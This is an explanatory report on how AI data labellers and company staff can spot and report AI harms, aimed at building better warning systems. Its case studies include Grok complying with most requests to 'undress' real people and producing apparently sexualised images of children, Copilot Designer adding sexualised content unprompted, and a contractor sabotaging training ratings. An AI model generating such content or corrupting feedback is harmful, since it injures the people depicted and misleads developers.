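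xAI had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 it had changed that rule. One person who worked on the image generator said they were told it was fine to label AI-made nude images of people. From the spring onwards, this person often saw requests for Grok to "undress" somebody, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

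Business Insider reported in 2025 that some xAI workers had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Twelve of the more than 30 current and former workers it interviewed said they had dealt with sexually explicit material, including requests for sexual content involving children, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, warned in the Business Insider investigation that a company without firm limits creates more grey areas for itself.

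The clearest internal warnings came from safety staff at X, who repeatedly told managers in meetings and messages that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people. X's filters were little help because they mostly recognised child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known images, which wouldn't include newly generated ones.

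In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could use them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Axios' *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors* (2026) reported that Grok's account posted on 2 January that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The chatbot wrote the post itself, so it's doubtful how far it counts as an admission by the company. Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok, that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that the company fixed the problem immediately whenever someone got round its limits by "adversarial hacking". Neither xAI nor X responded to the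 Post's detailed questions. Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. X announced new restrictions on images of real people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal, and xAI began recruiting more safety staff. OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) reported that a survivor of child abuse sued xAI in California in September 2026, alleging that Grok had used real images of her abuse to make new ones.

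This is the best evidence so far that labellers can see a public harm coming. Business Insider published its interviews months before the scandal, and the person who worked on the image generator had seen the "undress" requests months before that. But the 90% figure is one person's estimate, which the Post published only after the scandal. X users also knew and complained openly, and a post about it in June 2025 got more than 27 million views. Common Sense Media (2026) dates the first sexual deepfakes from Grok's account on X to summer 2025.

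A better reporting channel might not have changed much, because the company was deliberately loosening its limits on sexual content. Musk wanted people to spend more time with Grok, and despite the scandal, average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December. In terms of the four steps, people saw the problem, recognised it and, at X at least, reported it, but managers did not act in time. xAI can't blame a vendor for losing the message, because its own team did the labelling.

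### The footage from Meta's glasses

The Nairobi workers labelled video from Meta's AI-enabled glasses, which film what the wearer sees. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco vendor with a large office in Kenya. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, published the workers' accounts. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, the workers had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) reports that they also came across bank card details and conversations about crime and violence.

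The footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. But a worker quoted by Fortune (2026) doubted that the people in some of the videos understood this, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording". Labellers are well placed to judge that because they watch the videos and can tell when a user has probably forgotten the camera is on, which a lawyer at Meta couldn't learn by checking whether the user ticked a box.

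The warning had an effect outside the company. On 31 March Kenya's data protection authority confirmed that it was investigating, and more than 150 organisations signed a letter supporting the investigation. British regulators also opened an inquiry, and Meta faces a class action.

On 16 April, less than two months after the Swedish report, Sama gave 1,108 people in Nairobi notice of redundancy because Meta was ending its contract. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reports that Sama tried to save the jobs by persuading Meta to reconsider, but failed. The Next Web reported that workers got six days' notice, though Sama said it was following Kenyan redundancy law and would offer counselling. Meta said Sama had not met its standards. Stuff reported that Sama told the BBC it was surprised and had "consistently met" operational, security and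 quality standards.

The Next Web presents this as workers losing their jobs for talking. The timing makes that plausible, but a contract can end for several reasons. Sama and Meta were already fighting long-running lawsuits by former Facebook moderators, and Meta must have disliked a vendor's staff describing its customers' private videos to newspapers. Meta's motive may not matter much to labellers. After a few people spoke to journalists, over a thousand lost their jobs, most of whom had presumably said nothing. Anyone at another vendor who is thinking of speaking up now has to consider her colleagues' wages as well as her own.

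By November Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors that Perrigo (2026) reported on in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

### How conditions affect the ratings

Labellers who write to the Senate or talk to Swedish newspapers may not be typical. The Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth for the Communications Workers of America report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and had a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

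Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. A worker paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week earns $435. Three unpaid hours of waiting lower her real wage to $13.60 an hour, and eight lower it to $11.76.

The survey's figures on time and training bear more directly on safety. Many workers have an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these workers felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. Workers in the study also complained about suddenly losing access to work and about unclear evaluation metrics. Stackhouse and his colleagues had also said that Appen seemed to grade them in mysterious, automated ways.

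The survey can't establish that 87% of American labellers lack training. A union that campaigns for better conditions ran it, and unhappy workers are more likely to answer such a union's questions. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and such a sample would be hard to draw from a workforce scattered across so many contractors. But the workers Alba interviewed and the former rater who wrote SlashGear's article described the same problems, so these problems evidently aren't confined to one vendor or to the union's members.

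The earlier experiments suggest that short deadlines make labellers miss things. Poor conditions can also lead people to stop trying. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people, according to one internal document. One said that colleagues used AI for their ratings "all the time" and were often fired for it. Another shared what they described as their termination letter and said they had "felt no joy in the work". Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using AI in this way and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

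A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They weren't sure this made much difference, because hundreds of other people rated prompts too.

The preference formula used earlier gives a rough idea of how much difference it makes. Suppose 90% of attentive labellers prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one, which puts the safe answer about 2.2 points ahead. If a fifth of all labellers choose at random instead, the share of votes for the safe answer falls to

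$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$

and its lead shrinks to $\ln(0.82/0.18) \approx 1.5$. If that fifth deliberately picks what it takes to be the worse answer, and is right 90% of the time, the share falls to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ and the lead to about 1.0. The contractor is partly right, then. One saboteur among hundreds hardly matters, and even a fifth of the workforce wouldn't reverse the order here. But these numbers assume a danger that nearly everyone recognises. If only the nurse recognises a dangerous dose, and she happens to be the one clicking at random, nobody notices at all.

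Careless labelling harms warnings more than it harms average ratings. Careful labellers can outvote a careless one, but they can't report a conversation that only she was shown. A labeller who pastes a conversation into a chatbot and copies its verdict may submit reasonable ratings without having read the conversation, and she has good reason not to draw attention to her work. If a fifth of labellers don't read the conversations, a company loses about a fifth of its possible witnesses, though its rating data may still look fine.

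Strict policing of AI use may also discourage warnings. Cox describes an internal document that told contractors who check others' work not to explain why they suspected someone of using AI, since that would make it easier to hide. The signs they look for include repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. Keeping this secret is a sensible way to catch cheats, but it also prevents honest labellers from finding out what might get them dismissed. They might reasonably decide not to write a long, polished note about a safety problem in case it looks like a chatbot wrote it.

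### Where a warning gets lost

Lost pay is the simplest obstacle to giving warning. A labeller who is paid 75 cents for a three-minute task earns $15 an hour. If she spends six minutes explaining why an answer is dangerous, she loses $1.50. Many people would accept that loss if they thought it would prevent an injury. The fear of losing work is a much bigger deterrent. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that a complaint will cost her ten weeks' work, at the survey's median of $435 a week, her expected loss is $87, so she would need to be quite confident that somebody will read the complaint.

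Speed targets also discourage warnings. A labeller who spends nine minutes on a three-minute task because she is writing a note may look like a poor worker on her employer's dashboard, even though an early warning system needs that note. The targets affect which warnings get written, too. Flagging a slur takes a few seconds, but explaining a subtle error in a dosage or a contract can take much longer, so labellers are most likely to leave out the warnings that a filter would also miss.

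Non-disclosure agreements limit whom a labeller can tell. The contractors who spoke to Cox did so anonymously because they weren't permitted to talk to the press, and Alba's sources declined to be named for fear of losing their jobs. The union's study calls for workers to be able to organise without fear of violating such agreements. Whether these contracts would hold up against a real safety report is a legal question, and a labeller who is unsure what hers allows may well keep quiet even with people she is free to talk to. SlashGear summarises Guardian interviews with AI workers, many of whom have banned their own children from using AI and now warn friends and family about it, though friends and family can't fix the models.

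Even a determined labeller may not know where to send a warning. A labeller who wrote for SlashGear worked for several vendors and never knew which company's AI they were helping to shape. Some of the tasks involved getting a model to break its own rules on offensive content, which produces findings a developer needs. A labeller in that position can report only to the vendor. She can't write to the developer or check whether it has released the model, and she won't recognise the failure she reported if it later makes the news.

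The vendor, which depends on the client for its income, has to decide whether to pass the warning on. IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development* reports that Google ended its contract with Appen from March 2024, and that Appen said in a filing that it had not known of the decision beforehand. Google described this as part of a wider review of its suppliers, and nothing connects it with Stackhouse's letter. TechCabal describes a similar dependence in Kenya, where the whole industry relies heavily on a few large American clients. A vendor's manager knows that the client is paying for data on time. If she forwards a labeller's worry that the client's model is dangerous, the client may be grateful, but it may also conclude that the vendor's staff are slow, difficult or likely to talk to journalists. The idea that vendors suppress safety warnings for fear of losing contracts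 is an inference from these incentives. None of these cases includes a document showing it, though a manager could suppress a warning without writing anything down, by not forwarding it.

Long chains lose messages even when everyone in them means well. Suppose a flag has to pass through the vendor's team leader, the vendor's project manager and the developer's data team before it reaches safety staff, and that each of them forwards seven out of ten serious flags. Then

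$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34$$

so about a third of the flags arrive. Three hand-overs like these would cut the 6 successful warnings in 100 from the earlier four-step calculation to about 2. The figures are again invented, but they show why the instruction to Project Lily's reviewers to escalate "potential safety concerns" is only a start. Its value depends on how many people a concern must pass through before it reaches someone at OpenAI who can change the model, and on whether the reviewer ever hears back. A labeller who gets no answer to her first two notes has little reason to spend unpaid time on a third.

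## What do labellers need in order to report?

A labeller who recognises a danger needs a place to record it and paid time to explain it. She also needs reason to think that somebody will read the explanation and that she won't lose her job for writing it. Developers could provide most of this by changing their labelling software and their contracts with vendors. Nobody seems to have published a trial of a complete reporting system for labellers, so the case for such a system rests on evidence about its parts and on aviation, where pilots and mechanics have reported hazards confidentially for fifty years.

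### A workflow that can carry a warning

Suppose the nurse from the painkiller example sees the same two answers again. She rates them as her instructions require, then presses a separate button to flag the answer with the dangerous dose. The software adds her rating to the training data and puts her flag in a queue for people to read. The flag reaches the queue even if her nine colleagues outvote her rating.

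The button opens a text box, where she marks the sentence with the dose and writes that the dose would damage the liver. The box should accept hunches too. The InstructGPT team had reason to keep hunches out of its data, but nobody trains a model on these flags, so a wrong hunch wastes only the time it takes to read.

She can also skip an answer, or stop working on a kind of material, without losing pay. But if everyone skips an output, nobody reports it. The software should therefore prompt her for a reason when she skips, and pass disturbing outputs to a smaller group of people who have agreed to review them and have support for doing so.

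When a labeller opens the text box, the clock on her task stops and another starts for reporting. The vendor that employs her pays for the reporting time at her normal rate and leaves it out of her speed score. The developer should reimburse the vendor for this time, or the vendor will have a reason to discourage flags. Paying a bounty for each flag would be a mistake, because people would then flag almost anything.

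The flag goes directly to the developer's safety staff. With one hand-over instead of the three in the earlier example, 70% of serious flags would reach them, rather than about a third. The developer has to write this direct route into both the labeller's non-disclosure agreement and the vendor's contract, so that she can use it without wondering whether she is breaking a promise.

A named person at the developer has to answer labellers' reports within a set time, say one working day if somebody could get hurt. With a shared inbox, everyone can assume that a colleague is dealing with a report. The named person also needs the authority to order tests of the model on similar questions and to take the results to whoever decides whether to release the model.

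Finally, the nurse hears what happened to her report. The reply can be one line saying that the developer has corrected the dose or already knew about the error. If the safety staff disagree with her, they should explain why, since she may notice that they have misunderstood her.

Some developers have used parts of this, such as InstructGPT's Skip button and chat room. Coyne notes that Anthropic's researchers also kept a Slack channel open for hard cases. He objects that such discussions dilute the labellers' judgment with the researchers' own, though he accepts that they may be necessary in practice. For warnings, developers can easily fix this by having the labeller submit her rating and flag before she joins the discussion.

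### Which flags to check first

Somebody then has to read the flags, and most of them will be false alarms. Triage means sorting them by urgency and credibility so that staff examine the serious ones first. Suppose labellers read 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are dangerous, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If one labeller reads each output, the company gets

$$100 \times 0.6 = 60 \text{ true flags}, \qquad 99{,}900 \times 0.02 = 1{,}998 \text{ false flags}$$

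If two labellers have to flag an output independently before anyone checks it, the company gets

$$100 \times 0.6^2 = 36 \text{ true flags}, \qquad 99{,}900 \times 0.02^2 \approx 40 \text{ false flags}$$

| Rule | Dangerous outputs flagged | Dangerous outputs missed | Safe outputs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | 60 | 40 | 1,998 | 3% |
| Two flags needed | 36 | 64 | about 40 | 47% |

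At five minutes a flag, the one-flag rule takes an expert about 172 hours, or a month of full-time work. The two-flag rule takes just over six hours. It saves about 165 hours of expert time but misses 24 dangerous outputs, or roughly seven hours saved for each one missed. Seven hours is worth spending to find a lethal dose, but probably not to find a rude remark. A company could reasonably check any output flagged even once for injury, weapons or child abuse, and wait for a second flag about anything milder.

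The second flag also takes time. If a second labeller reads all 100,000 outputs at three minutes each, that adds 5,000 hours. If she reads only the 2,058 outputs already flagged, it adds about 103 hours and gives the same result.

The 64 misses matter less if the dangerous outputs share a cause. If all 100 come from one fault in the model, the 36 flagged examples are more than enough to find it, but if each comes from a separate fault, 64 faults go unnoticed. Triage staff should therefore group similar flags before deciding how serious they are.

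All these figures assume that the two labellers make their mistakes independently. Real labellers share instructions, deadlines and often gaps in their knowledge, and some may use the same chatbot to help them. If $p$ is the chance that one labeller flags an output and $\rho$ is the correlation between two labellers' decisions, then

$$P(\text{both flag}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the two labellers judge independently, $\rho$ is 0 and the earlier figures hold. But their judgements can be correlated, because a harmless chemistry question can look alarming to both. With a modest correlation of 0.3, the two-flag rule gives 43 true flags and about 627 false ones, nearly sixteen times as many false flags as before. If the labellers always agreed, $\rho$ would be 1 and requiring a second flag would change nothing.

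The extra true flags are mostly for dangers that are easy to recognise. A flag from the nurse would still fail the two-flag rule if the second reader knew nothing about medicine. Somebody with relevant training should do the second reading, and a flag that makes a factual claim, such as "this dose is too high", should go straight to someone who can look it up.

### Training

Labellers need to know which dangers the developer wants reported and what those dangers look like in a real answer. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and campaign groups, publishes standards for this sort of work, which it calls data enrichment. Its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) recommend that instructions typically include examples of correctly and incorrectly completed tasks, with a few practice tasks for difficult work. They also recommend that developers first test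 the instructions in a pilot with people like those who will do the job. Partnership on AI's guidance on choosing a vendor (2024) suggests asking whether the vendor can run such pilots and collect workers' comments before the project grows.

The most useful worked examples for warnings are probably close calls. A labeller might learn more from two nearly identical answers about a child's fever, one of which gives the adult dose, than from an answer that recommends drinking bleach. She should also see a few outputs that are unpleasant but don't need a flag.

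Training should also tell labellers whose judgment to use. Coyne argues that RLHF instructions often leave this unclear, so some labellers guess what the designers want while others apply their own standards. For example, the InstructGPT team mostly wanted labellers to reflect the team's preferences. But it also tested applicants on flagging sensitive text and asked how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which makes more sense if it wanted their independent judgment. If ratings and flags are separate, the company can tell labellers to follow its policy when rating and their own judgment when flagging.

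There is little evidence that training labellers produces more warnings. The earlier image study included policy-trained raters but didn't measure reporting. A developer could test this by hiding known dangerous outputs among ordinary tasks and comparing trained labellers with untrained ones. It would have to measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because training could raise both. In the triage example, raising the hit rate from 60% to 70% would find ten more dangerous outputs, but raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3% would add 999 false flags.

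### Pay, renewal and anonymity

Under the sourcing guidelines, developers pay at least the local living wage, including for time spent on training, reading instructions and reviewing work. If the living wage is $20 an hour and a task takes three minutes, plus one for instructions and checking, a labeller can do 15 tasks an hour, so each should pay $1.33. A rate based only on the three minutes would be $1.

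Paying labellers for the time they spend reporting adds very little to the wage bill. If one task in 50 leads to a six-minute note, the average task takes about seven seconds longer, which raises the bill by 3%. The employer has to pay for those minutes when a labeller spends them on a note. Adding 3% to everybody's rate instead wouldn't encourage warnings, because a labeller who never flagged anything would earn it too.

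Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024) includes questions for each development team about pay, such as whether it accounts for training time and covers all completed work. Partnership on AI also reports that DeepMind has put the Partnership's sourcing guidelines into practice. This shows that a large developer can adopt the guidelines, but not whether its labellers report more dangers as a result.

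Paying labellers to report won't help much if they expect to lose their next contract for doing so. Fairwork (2025), a research project, interviewed 32 current and recent workers at Sama in Kenya and Uganda. Sama had a grievance procedure and a whistleblowing channel, but workers said they kept quiet for fear of non-renewal or of being "benched" without pay between contracts. One said that freedom of speech existed "on paper but not in practice". After Sama refused to allow site access or a company-wide survey, Fairwork recruited partly through unions and worker groups, so the workers it interviewed may have been unhappier than most.

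Sama promised safeguards to keep a worker's grievance history out of decisions about her contract. Fairwork gave no credit for them because it couldn't yet see any effect, and with Sama now closing down, nobody is likely to find out whether they worked. Sama had made 24 commitments after Fairwork's 2023 assessment, and two years later there were seven that Fairwork could not confirm Sama had kept. Sama's score fell from 5 out of 10 to 3, partly because Fairwork no longer counted unfulfilled promises.

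A developer could check this sort of promise by asking an auditor to compare the renewal rates of labellers who flagged serious problems with those of labellers who had similar performance scores but flagged nothing. A large gap would need explaining. The developer should also promise the vendor that it won't end a contract because workers sent it safety flags.

Anonymity is hard to guarantee because the software records who read each conversation. If only three people read it, leaving a name off the flag gives little protection. Confidentiality is more realistic. The safety staff can send questions to a numbered account, while an independent body holds the list that links numbers to names and the vendor receives neither the list nor the text of the flag. Labellers who don't trust this arrangement should still be able to report anonymously, though that makes it harder to ask them follow-up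 questions.

### The psychological cost of looking

Some labellers spend their days reading about violence and abuse. The best-known case began about a year before ChatGPT's release. TIME reported that Richard Mathenge and dozens of colleagues at Sama spent months classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train its model to avoid such text. "We were dealing with serious trauma," Mathenge said.

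*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) brought the project to public attention. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) gives Perrigo's figure for the lowest-paid workers as $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax. DailyAI reported that a Sama spokesperson gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. The two ranges may be compatible, since Perrigo's covers only the lowest paid and counts pay after tax. According to documents seen by CBS News, OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker, which presumably also had to cover Sama's managers and offices.

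Mophat Okinyi, another worker on the project, said he read up to 700 passages a day, or one every 41 seconds over an eight-hour day, many of them about sexual violence. He began avoiding people, and his pregnant wife left him, saying he had changed. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that he and three others petitioned the Kenyan government to investigate their conditions. In May 2023, Mathenge was among 150 African AI workers who voted to form a union.

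These accounts can't show how common such harm is. The closest figures come from content moderators, who review users' posts rather than AI outputs. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. An earlier anonymous online survey had found moderate to severe distress in 35% of respondents, perhaps because distressed people were more likely to answer.

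Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than monthly. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored barely higher than the least exposed group. Rotating people so that nobody sees such material daily might therefore help a lot, though a one-time survey can't establish that the exposure caused the distress.

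Moderators who used counselling and other wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering) than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. Moderators who worried about confidentiality did worse on all three measures. This may be because distress makes people more suspicious, but a labeller who thinks her counsellor talks to her manager still has good reason to avoid counselling. Employers could pay for an outside service that gives them no information about individuals.

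The work doesn't harm everyone. Half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. But *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder.

Red-teamers have an additional burden because they help to create the material. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, after each success they document how harmful the output is and then start again. The paper compares them with content moderators, which seems fair, though moderators don't have to think up new ways to obtain the content.

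Labellers who are harmed by their work may also give fewer warnings. Spence and DeMarco cite earlier research in which moderators reported cynicism, desensitisation and detachment. Someone who no longer reacts to a violent passage may be less likely to flag it, although nobody seems to have measured this directly. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) examines altering distressing images before moderators look at them, but this can't protect people who read text, as Mathenge and Okinyi did.

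### Knowing what the work is for

A labeller needs to know who the client is to tell whether the direct route leads to the right company. She also needs to know how the client will use her rating and, above all, whether the public can already use the model. If an early test version recommends a dangerous dose, that may be an ordinary training problem, but the same answer from a live product could injure someone the same day.

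Existing standards give labellers only some of the information they need to report. Under Fairwork's principles, a contract must identify the party that employs the worker. For most labellers that is the vendor, so they may still not know whose model they are rating. Developers can't always see what happens further down the supply chain either. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line* quotes one developer who said there was "no transparency in data labeling" and asked for guidance.

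Developers have reasons for secrecy, since a labeller might leak an unreleased product or rate a famous company's model more generously because of its name. But giving her a code name for the model and marking it "live" or "unreleased" would let her judge how urgent a flag is without revealing much. The developer could disclose its identity when she files a serious flag, and her non-disclosure agreement could explicitly allow her to report the problem.

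A labeller also needs to know what happened to earlier flags, both her own and other people's. Sama committed to giving workers aggregated grievance data once a year. That data might show whether managers resolve complaints at all, but a labeller couldn't use it to find out whether the dose she flagged in March was still wrong in April. A short monthly bulletin with real examples would be more useful, and would also help train labellers.

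### How aviation collects warnings

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

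The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon handed the reports to NASA, which doesn't punish pilots, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. Anyone may report, including pilots, cabin crew, controllers and mechanics. The FAA has promised not to seek information that would identify anyone who reports, and NASA has promised not to release it. The FAA says nobody has breached that confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

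Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details and returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of the report. If analysts see a hazard, they alert an organisation that can fix it, because NASA has no authority to do so itself. One report can be enough to prompt action. For instance, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted cross.

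The immunity is limited. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule if it learns of the incident from another source, but it won't fine her or suspend her certificate. To qualify, she must have broken the rule by accident and reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when she became aware of it or should have. She must also have had no finding against her in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name included.

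The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally gets more than 10,000. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert can still be useful, since analysts also use them for research and a monthly newsletter. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. The volume suggests that people trust the system, though some presumably report mainly to protect their certificates.

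An outside recipient, quick screening by experts and the dated receipt would all suit AI labellers well. The receipt would carry a number that lets a labeller look up the outcome after the recipient has deleted her name. A shared body could also tell one developer about a failure that labellers had found in another's model. Nobody gave TWA that kind of warning. The body's reports would be easier to check than NASA's, because a developer usually has the exact prompt and answer that a labeller flagged. NASA can't replay a flight, and its *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports.

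Volume would be a bigger problem. At the rates in the triage example, half a million outputs would produce about as many flags as NASA receives reports in a month. An older InvestigateWest article described about ten part-time experts reading record numbers of aviation reports on a budget that had stayed flat since 1997. An AI reporting body would need more staff or an automatic first sort, and should probably take only serious flags that the developer had failed to answer.

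The immunity given to pilots would hardly carry over to labellers. A pilot often reports her own mistake and fears the regulator, which can promise not to punish her. The nurse has made no mistake and fears that the vendor will stop sending her work. Waiving a fine would not prevent that, and neither NASA nor the FAA has had to protect reporters from it.

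## What have engineers warned about, and what followed?

Engineers and other staff inside an AI company have a large advantage over labellers because no vendor stands between them and the people who decide on a release. Their warnings usually fail at the last of the four steps. In most cases that have become public since 2023, somebody with authority heard the warning and weighed it against a launch date, a good test result or a user's privacy. The warnings concerned unsafe outputs, flawed incentives in training, rushed releases and weak security. Managers mostly decided against the people who raised these concerns, although in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model because of its own tests.

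### Unsafe outputs

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, warned the company about Copilot Designer, its text-to-image tool. According to Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies and sexualized women next to car crashes*, he had spent months red-teaming the tool, and it had produced images of demons about to eat an infant and Darth Vader beside mutilated children. Jones was especially worried that users didn't have to ask for such things. WHDH's *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive* quotes his example that, given the prompt "car accident", the tool tended to add a sexualised woman to some of the pictures. ABC17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials* lists underage drinking, drug use and conspiracy theories among the other content he reported.

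Jones said he repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer, or at least to give the phone app a mature age rating (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2024). He wrote in a letter, quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, that Microsoft refused to withdraw it. He also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to alert the public to problems with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model. In February 2024 he met US Senate staff, and on 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers. The commission confirmed to the Associated Press that it had his letter but wouldn't comment further (Fortune, 2024).

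Anyone could check this warning by typing "car accident", and CNBC produced similar images. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI Resource*, a collection of cases from an organisation that supports insiders, records that Microsoft never withdrew the product but has since updated some safety features. Jones told the Associated Press that the core problem was in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT users wouldn't get the same harmful images because Microsoft and OpenAI added different safeguards. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem without waiting for OpenAI.

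Staff can also find that company policy allows unsafe outputs. In August 2025, journalists published details of a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. The AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it. A labeller following this policy would have had to mark those conversations as safe, so a higher hit rate wouldn't have helped. After publication, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation.

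### The Tumbler Ridge account

The most serious warning on record was about a ChatGPT user, Jesse Van Rootselaar. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged her account to human reviewers after she had spent several days describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and finally herself.

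According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026), OpenAI said it referred users to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had identified no planning that met this threshold. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the police and discovered that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account.

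The parties dispute who made the decision in 2025, and why. Victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. In thirty complaints filed in September 2026, plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as replying that it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Kwon said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part in these decisions.

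Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province has also sued, claiming that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by following its reviewers' advice. In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss 41 suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). No court has yet decided which account is right. But on 3 December a judge ordered that most of the conversations go on the public record, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), so outsiders should soon be able to judge how clear the warning signs were.

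Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its rule was poorly suited to early warnings, because requiring imminent danger excludes the warnings that leave the most time to act. The attack came about eight months after the reviewers read the conversations, so it may well not have been imminent when they read them.

OpenAI has since changed the rule. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister on 26 February that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a referral. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would refer the account it had closed in June. OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, apparently before the attack. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of accounts closed under the old criteria, which might have caught this one.

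It is much easier to identify the dangerous account after an attack. If reviewers see 1,000 accounts this worrying in a year and one of the users later attacks somebody, referring them all means giving the police the private conversations of 999 people who would have hurt nobody. These numbers are invented, and the real ones matter a great deal. It is also uncertain whether the police would have prevented the attack. Still, the reviewers who wanted to call them had recognised the danger and reported it in time, which is about as much as anyone in an early warning system can be expected to do.

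### A reward for flattery

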